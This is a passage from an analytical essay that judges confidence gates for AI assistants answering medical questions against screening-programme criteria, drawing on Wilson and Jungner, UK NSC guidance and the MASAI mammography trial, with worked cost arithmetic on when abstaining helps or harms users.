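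That figure is too low for most real decisions, because a doctor's mistake often does less harm than the assistant's. A doctor can examine the patient, arrange another appointment and change the treatment if it isn't working. Suppose these checks reduce the harm from a doctor's error to 4, while the harm from the assistant's stays at 9. With *r* at 0.47 and no harm from delay, referral is worth −1.65 and the threshold rises to about 0.74. An assistant that was right 80% of the time should still answer, but the advantage over referral would be much smaller.

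An assistant at home can ask a parent questions, but unlike MAI-DxO in the simulation, it also can't order a blood test and read the result a moment later. Diagnosis is also a different task from deciding how soon someone needs care. Ranji argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that clinicians still do better than AI tools at real-world triage, and that this should be the decisive test for such tools. The missed emergencies in these studies support that caution, although few of the studies gave doctors the same cases under the same conditions.

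The assistant's answer should be compared with the help that the particular user can get. For the parent whose daughter has swallowed paracetamol, a poisons line may answer within minutes and is very likely to be right, so *r* is high and *d* is small. Unless the assistant's own answer is about as reliable, it should refer the parent to the poisons line. For someone who would wait three weeks to see a doctor about a persistent rash, *d* is much larger, and a well-supported answer from the assistant could be better than a referral alone.

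## Judging a confidence gate by the criteria for screening programmes

A confidence gate works like a screening test in medicine. Breast cancer screening checks large numbers of apparently healthy women to find the few who probably have the disease, and a gate checks large numbers of draft answers, most of them sound, to find the few that are probably wrong. Health services have learned that an accurate test can still leave people worse off, so they require much more than accuracy before they offer one. A developer can apply the same criteria to a gate.

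### Why an accurate test is not enough

The best-known criteria for screening programmes are the ten principles in Wilson and Jungner's *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (1968), a book for the World Health Organization. According to Schielen's *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34* (2025), Wilson and Jungner drew on lists that American authors had published over the previous 15 years.

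A test result helps people only if it leads to effective action. Wilson and Jungner describe mass chest X-rays, which could find lung cancer before it caused symptoms. Treatment at the time was not effective enough for earlier detection to help much, so in at least one survey, the patients whose cancer doctors found this way survived little or no longer than those who had gone to a doctor because they felt ill.

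Screening harms some of the people who take part. *Half a Century of Wilson & Jungner* (Sturdy, Miller and colleagues, 2020) quotes three screening specialists: "All screening programmes do harm. Some do good as well". False alarms lead to worry and further tests, missed cases lead to false reassurance, and some people receive treatment for a disease that would never have troubled them.

AI tools for doctors show the same gap between accuracy and benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The model alone scored 92%, but physicians who had it scored 76% and those who didn't scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

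The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), which makes recommendations on screening in Britain, has expanded the principles to 20. Some of the UK NSC's *Criteria for a population screening programme*, in the version of September 2022, concern genetic mutations and have no equivalent for an assistant. Six requirements transfer well:

- The problem is important because it is common, severe or both.
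- Researchers have validated the test, know how its results are distributed in the target population, and have agreed on a cut-off.
- There is an agreed policy for people who test positive.
- Staff and facilities are ready to receive them.
- High-quality randomised trials show that the programme reduces death or illness, and its benefits outweigh its harms.
- Someone monitors the programme against agreed quality standards.

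Wilson and Jungner's ten principles don't mention trials, though their text argues for them at length. The UK committee made them a criterion.

### When most of the stopped answers are right

Suppose an assistant drafts 100,000 answers to high-stakes questions, and 2,000 of them are wrong. A gate catches 80% of the wrong drafts and also stops 10% of the right ones. Those rates sound respectable, but they produce these counts:

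| | Wrong drafts | Right drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate stops | 1,600 | 9,800 | 11,400 |
| Gate releases | 400 | 88,200 | 88,600 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only 14% of the stopped drafts were wrong. Correct drafts outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate stops more correct drafts than wrong ones. The gate lowers the share of released answers that are wrong from 2% to about 0.45%, but 400 wrong answers still reach users.

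Whether this is a good trade depends on the costs. Compared with answering everything, the gate avoids 1,600 errors, loses 9,800 right answers and leaves 11,400 people without an answer. It therefore comes out ahead when

1,600*L* > 9,800 + 11,400*C*

If abstaining does no harm, it is worthwhile only when an error does more than about 6.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The threshold rises to about 9.7 times if abstaining does half as much harm as a right answer does good, and to about 20.4 times if it does twice as much.

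The 14% is therefore not in itself a flaw in the gate. The average stopped draft has an 86% chance of being right, which is too low to release it if a wrong answer loses 9 points, a right answer gains 1 and silence scores 0, because the threshold is then 90%.

The base rate of errors changes the result far more than most people would expect. Here are the same gate's results when the assistant is better or worse:

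| Share of drafts that are wrong | Share of stopped drafts that are wrong | *L* needed if *C* = 0 | *L* needed if *C* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.6% | 62 | 94 |
| 2% | 14% | 6.1 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 47% | 1.1 | 2.2 |

If a developer switches to a model that makes a tenth as many errors but leaves the gate unchanged, a useful gate may become harmful. A gate with accurate probabilities would adjust, because it would assign higher confidence to most of the better model's drafts and release them. The rates of 80% and 10% stay fixed only if the gate uses a crude signal or a score that nobody has recalibrated.

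The main way to improve the gate is to reduce its false alarms. If it caught every wrong draft but still stopped 10% of the right ones, the error cost needed (with *C* = 0) would fall only from 6.1 to 4.9. If it still caught 80% of the wrong drafts but stopped only 1.5% of the right ones, the error cost needed would fall to 0.9. Breast screening has a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. Fewer than one in a hundred of the women screened in a large Swedish trial had cancer, but because of that low rate, 25% to 28% of those recalled did (interim figures in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*).

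Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Wilson and Jungner illustrate this with a blood test for anaemia in 100 people, 20 of whom have it. A cut-off of 12 grams of haemoglobin per 100 ml catches 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags 10 of the healthy 80. A cut-off of 10 grams catches 15 and wrongly flags 2.

A gate with those two settings, applied to the 100,000 drafts, would give these scores when an error costs 10 and silence nothing:

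| Setting | Wrong drafts stopped | Right drafts stopped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 0 | 78,000 |
| Lenient (like 10 g) | 1,500 | 2,450 | 90,550 |
| Strict (like 12 g) | 1,900 | 12,250 | 84,750 |

Each stricter setting should be compared with the one before it. Both settings here beat answering everything, but going from lenient to strict gives up 9,800 right answers to catch 400 more errors. That is worthwhile only if an error does more than 24.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A developer who compared the strict setting only with answering everything could adopt it and think it a success even if the lenient one was better.

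### MASAI: a score that decided how much checking to do

The best outcome evidence for anything like a confidence gate comes from mammography. In many European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few show cancer. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide which images needed a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading of their mammograms or to reading with AI. The software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader.

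*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, presented the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the same women, reported in Sánchez's review.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
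| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The most important row is interval cancers, which screening missed and which were diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The researchers counted them because a high detection rate could hide an increase in missed cancers. They had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with standard reading. The data were consistent with a rate between 35% lower and 18% higher, so the trial narrowly passed. It is good evidence that AI-supported reading misses at most slightly more cancers than standard reading, but weak evidence that it misses fewer.

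The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret, because screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but led to only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused harm. The UK NSC's *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022) warns that finding more of these harmless cancers could shift the balance of harms and benefits by causing needless treatment and anxiety. MASAI didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it doesn't show how screening with AI affects either.

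A gate can have the same problem. Some wrong drafts would never hurt anyone, perhaps because the user would notice the mistake or wouldn't act on it. A developer who counts every wrong draft the gate stops as a harm prevented will overstate the gate's benefit.

Most evidence on AI triage in mammography is weaker than MASAI's. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations. The study's results suggest that sending only high-risk scans to a second reader could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. But a study of old scans can't show how radiologists would behave if they knew the software had rated a scan low-risk. Nearly all the research on gates for language models is also retrospective, using stored answers.

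British authorities have moved slowly. A 2021 review for the UK NSC found the evidence too weak and too scarce to recommend AI for reading mammograms. In 2023 the UK NSC sponsored a call for prospective research on how medical staff would interact with the software and how it would affect women's health. On 23 November 2026 England launched a £10 million trial that should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Zhang's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026) reports that at least one radiologist will still read every image, and that the health service will change its practice only if the evidence shows AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as the present system.

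In MASAI, a high score from the software brought in another radiologist, and the software never withheld a woman's result. Most language-model experiments use a much cruder confidence gate, which gives the user no answer when the score is low. A gate that followed MASAI's approach would send low-scoring drafts to a second check, such as a search of official guidance, a different model or a pharmacist.

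Suppose the second check releases 90% of the right drafts that the gate stopped and blocks 90% of the wrong ones. With an error cost of 9 and a silence cost of 0.5, the results for the 100,000 drafts are:

| | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | No answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 98,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 80,000 |
| Gate, then refuse | 88,200 | 400 | 11,400 | 78,900 |
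| Gate, then check again | 97,020 | 560 | 2,420 | 90,770 |

With outcomes weighted this way, refusing every doubtful draft is slightly worse than having no gate. Rechecking those drafts is much better than either, as long as the effort of each check is valued at less than about 0.94 of a right answer. The gate is useful mainly because it limits rechecking to 11,400 drafts instead of 100,000. The gain depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first, so asking the same model whether it is sure would achieve much less.

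MASAI can't show how much of its benefit came from this sorting, because the software also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. A trial of a gate should change only the gate.

### Applying the criteria to confidence gates

| Criterion | What it requires of a gate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Important problem | Wrong answers to the questions it covers can cause serious loss | Met |
| Validated test, agreed cut-off | Confidence identifies wrong drafts on users' real questions, at a threshold that someone has justified | Partly met |
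| Policy for positives | A stopped draft leads to a defined next step | Partly met |
| Facilities | Someone can take that step when the user needs it | Partly met |
| Benefit exceeds harm in trials | People with the gated assistant come to less harm | Untested |
| Continuing quality control | Staff repeat the checks as models, prompts and users change | Partly met |

**Importance.** A problem can be rare and still important. Wilson and Jungner's example is phenylketonuria, an extremely rare inherited condition that warrants screening because the consequences are so serious unless doctors treat it very early in life. Wrong advice about a child's overdose is important for the same reason. The UK criteria also require an understanding of how the condition develops, and the evidence on that is poor. The triage studies don't follow what happens after the assistant's reply, and webPOISONCONTROL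 lost track of most of the people it advised to stay at home.

**The test and its cut-off.** Confidence is an indirect sign of error, and indirect signs can fail badly. Doctors once screened for glaucoma by measuring pressure in the eye, but Wilson and Jungner cite a survey in which as many glaucoma patients had normal pressure as raised. A confidence gate similarly misses confidently wrong answers, such as those on psychiatric emergencies. Gates pass some tests on familiar questions, but their calibration often fails to transfer to new ones.

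A cut-off that seems reasonable can also class a surprisingly large number of people as ill. In the 1960s, a common blood-sugar criterion would have classed about 13% of adults in England and Wales as diabetic, and nobody knew whether treating the borderline cases did any good. Wilson and Jungner thought researchers could find a reasonable cut-off by randomly assigning treatment to people in the borderline range. A developer could similarly randomise how the gate handles drafts near its threshold. Toxicologists agreed on cut-offs for each ingredient in webPOISONCONTROL, but no comparable process produced the thresholds of 0.65, 0.85 or 0.90 in the experiments on language models.

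Wilson and Jungner considered effective treatment perhaps the most important criterion for screening. A gate that blocks a wrong draft answer about paracetamol but offers nothing in its place detects the problem without treating it. Narrow services such as webPOISONCONTROL and Noora Health's handle this better because they pass difficult cases to a poison centre or a nurse. General-purpose assistants usually recommend a professional without saying which one or what to tell them.

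Vague referrals also cause trouble in screening. Wilson and Jungner warn about sending people with doubtful results to family doctors who had no part in designing the programme. Some patients who need treatment may then go without it, while others with equivocal results end up on long-term treatment. A parent who tells a doctor only that "the AI said to ask you" puts the doctor in much the same position. The referral should state what the assistant couldn't establish, such as the strength of the tablets.

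**Facilities.** If 40,000 people a day asked a high-stakes health question, the gate in the example would stop about 4,560 drafts, of which 3,920 would be right. At five minutes each, these drafts would take 380 hours of staff time a day, or roughly 50 full shifts. A large AI company could afford that, but finding people with the right licences in every country and language, at all hours, would be much harder. An early American list of screening criteria, which Schielen reproduces, noted that false positives burden diagnostic services and also discredit screening. Users who keep getting referrals for questions the assistant could have answered will probably stop following them, even when they need one.

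But waiting for perfect facilities would be a mistake. Another list in Schielen's history, drawn from a 1951 conference, includes the principle that a lack of facilities shouldn't rule out screening if the community might be willing to deal with the needs it reveals. Abstaining does more harm where other help is poor, so the developer should lower the gate's confidence threshold where users have nowhere else to turn.

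**Trials.** Experiments have tested gates on trivia and exam questions, but nobody acted on the answers, so the results can't show whether a gate helps people. The Oxford trial measured people's decisions, but it compared assistants with other sources of information, not gated assistants with ungated ones.

A trial modelled on MASAI would randomly assign users to the same assistant with or without the gate, then follow both groups. It would count harms that came to light after the gate had released a wrong answer, the equivalent of interval cancers. It would also count harms among people who got no answer, which a test that only grades answers can't detect. Suppose that 100,000 people in each group ask one question, and that one wrong answer in a hundred leads to serious harm. Errors would then harm about 20 people without the gate and 4 with it. But the gate would also leave 11,400 people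 without an answer, and if more than about one in 700 of them came to equally serious harm as a result, the gate would do more harm than good.

An AI company could enrol that many people in a day. Following them up would take longer and require their consent. Such a trial is also somewhat urgent. Wilson and Jungner observed that once doctors regard a treatment as normal, withholding it for a trial comes to seem unethical, and beliefs about its effects pass into "the realm of folklore". If refusing doubtful medical questions became the accepted mark of a responsible assistant, a company might struggle to justify a comparison group that got answers.

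**Quality control.** Sturdy and colleagues point out that screening tests and the practices around them usually keep changing after adoption, which makes it hard to know whether the original evidence still applies. Language models change much faster. MASAI's final results came out three years after the last woman enrolled, by which time an AI company would have replaced its model several times. A trial should therefore test a procedure, including how staff recalibrate the gate for each new model, rather than one version of the software. The company could also run a small randomised comparison permanently.

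Staff need to check systems after deployment. Sánchez's review cites a sepsis-prediction model already in use in hospitals. When independent researchers tested it, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time. Public tests of general-purpose assistants, such as those behind Artificial Analysis's hallucination rates, are updated to include new models, but they cover factual questions, not what happens to users. Noora Health tracks missed emergencies and needless escalations in real messages, which is closer to what a screening programme would require.

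### Where the analogy breaks down

Health services offer screening to people who haven't asked for help. Wilson and Jungner distinguish sharply between these people, who are presumably well, and patients who come with a complaint. If a service decides not to screen, these people carry on as before, so it makes sense to wait until trials have shown a benefit. An assistant's user is more like the patient. The parent who has found the open packet will do something about it tonight whether or not the assistant answers.

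A lack of trial evidence is a reason not to start a screening programme, but it isn't enough to justify an assistant abstaining on medical questions, because abstaining also affects what people do and needs evidence too. The fairest trial would include a third group of people using their usual sources, because the gated and ungated assistants could both turn out to be worse than a telephone call to a poisons line.

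False alarms can also do much less harm in a gate than in a screening programme. A woman recalled after a mammogram may worry for days and have a needle biopsy before she learns that she doesn't have cancer. If a gate stops a correct draft and a search confirms it four seconds later, the user never knows. Wilson and Jungner would accept a fairly high rate of false positives to keep missed cases very rare, and an assistant can follow that advice with little harm to users if its gate triggers a quick second check. If the gate simply refuses instead, every false alarm denies the user a correct answer.

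A user who gets a refusal can also reword the question and try again, whereas a woman with a suspicious mammogram doesn't have it repeated until one comes back clear. Suppose the assistant drafts the same wrong answer each time, and the gate has an 80% chance of catching it on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the wrong answer has a 36% chance of getting through within two tries and a 49% chance within three. Real attempts are probably not fully independent, but a gate's performance on single questions will still overstate how well it protects a user who keeps trying. The gate should take earlier refusals in the conversation into account.

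Finally, people can decline screening, and under the UK NSC's ethical framework (2021), programmes should help them make an informed choice. A gate usually acts without the user's knowledge. An assistant could instead say that it has a possible answer, explain why it doubts it, and let adults asking about their own affairs decide whether to see it. The framework calls for more care when someone can't choose for themselves, and says that whoever chooses for them should understand the benefits and harms to that person. A parent deciding whether to see a doubtful answer would need to know how it could harm the child if it were wrong, and how quickly a poisons line could give a better one.
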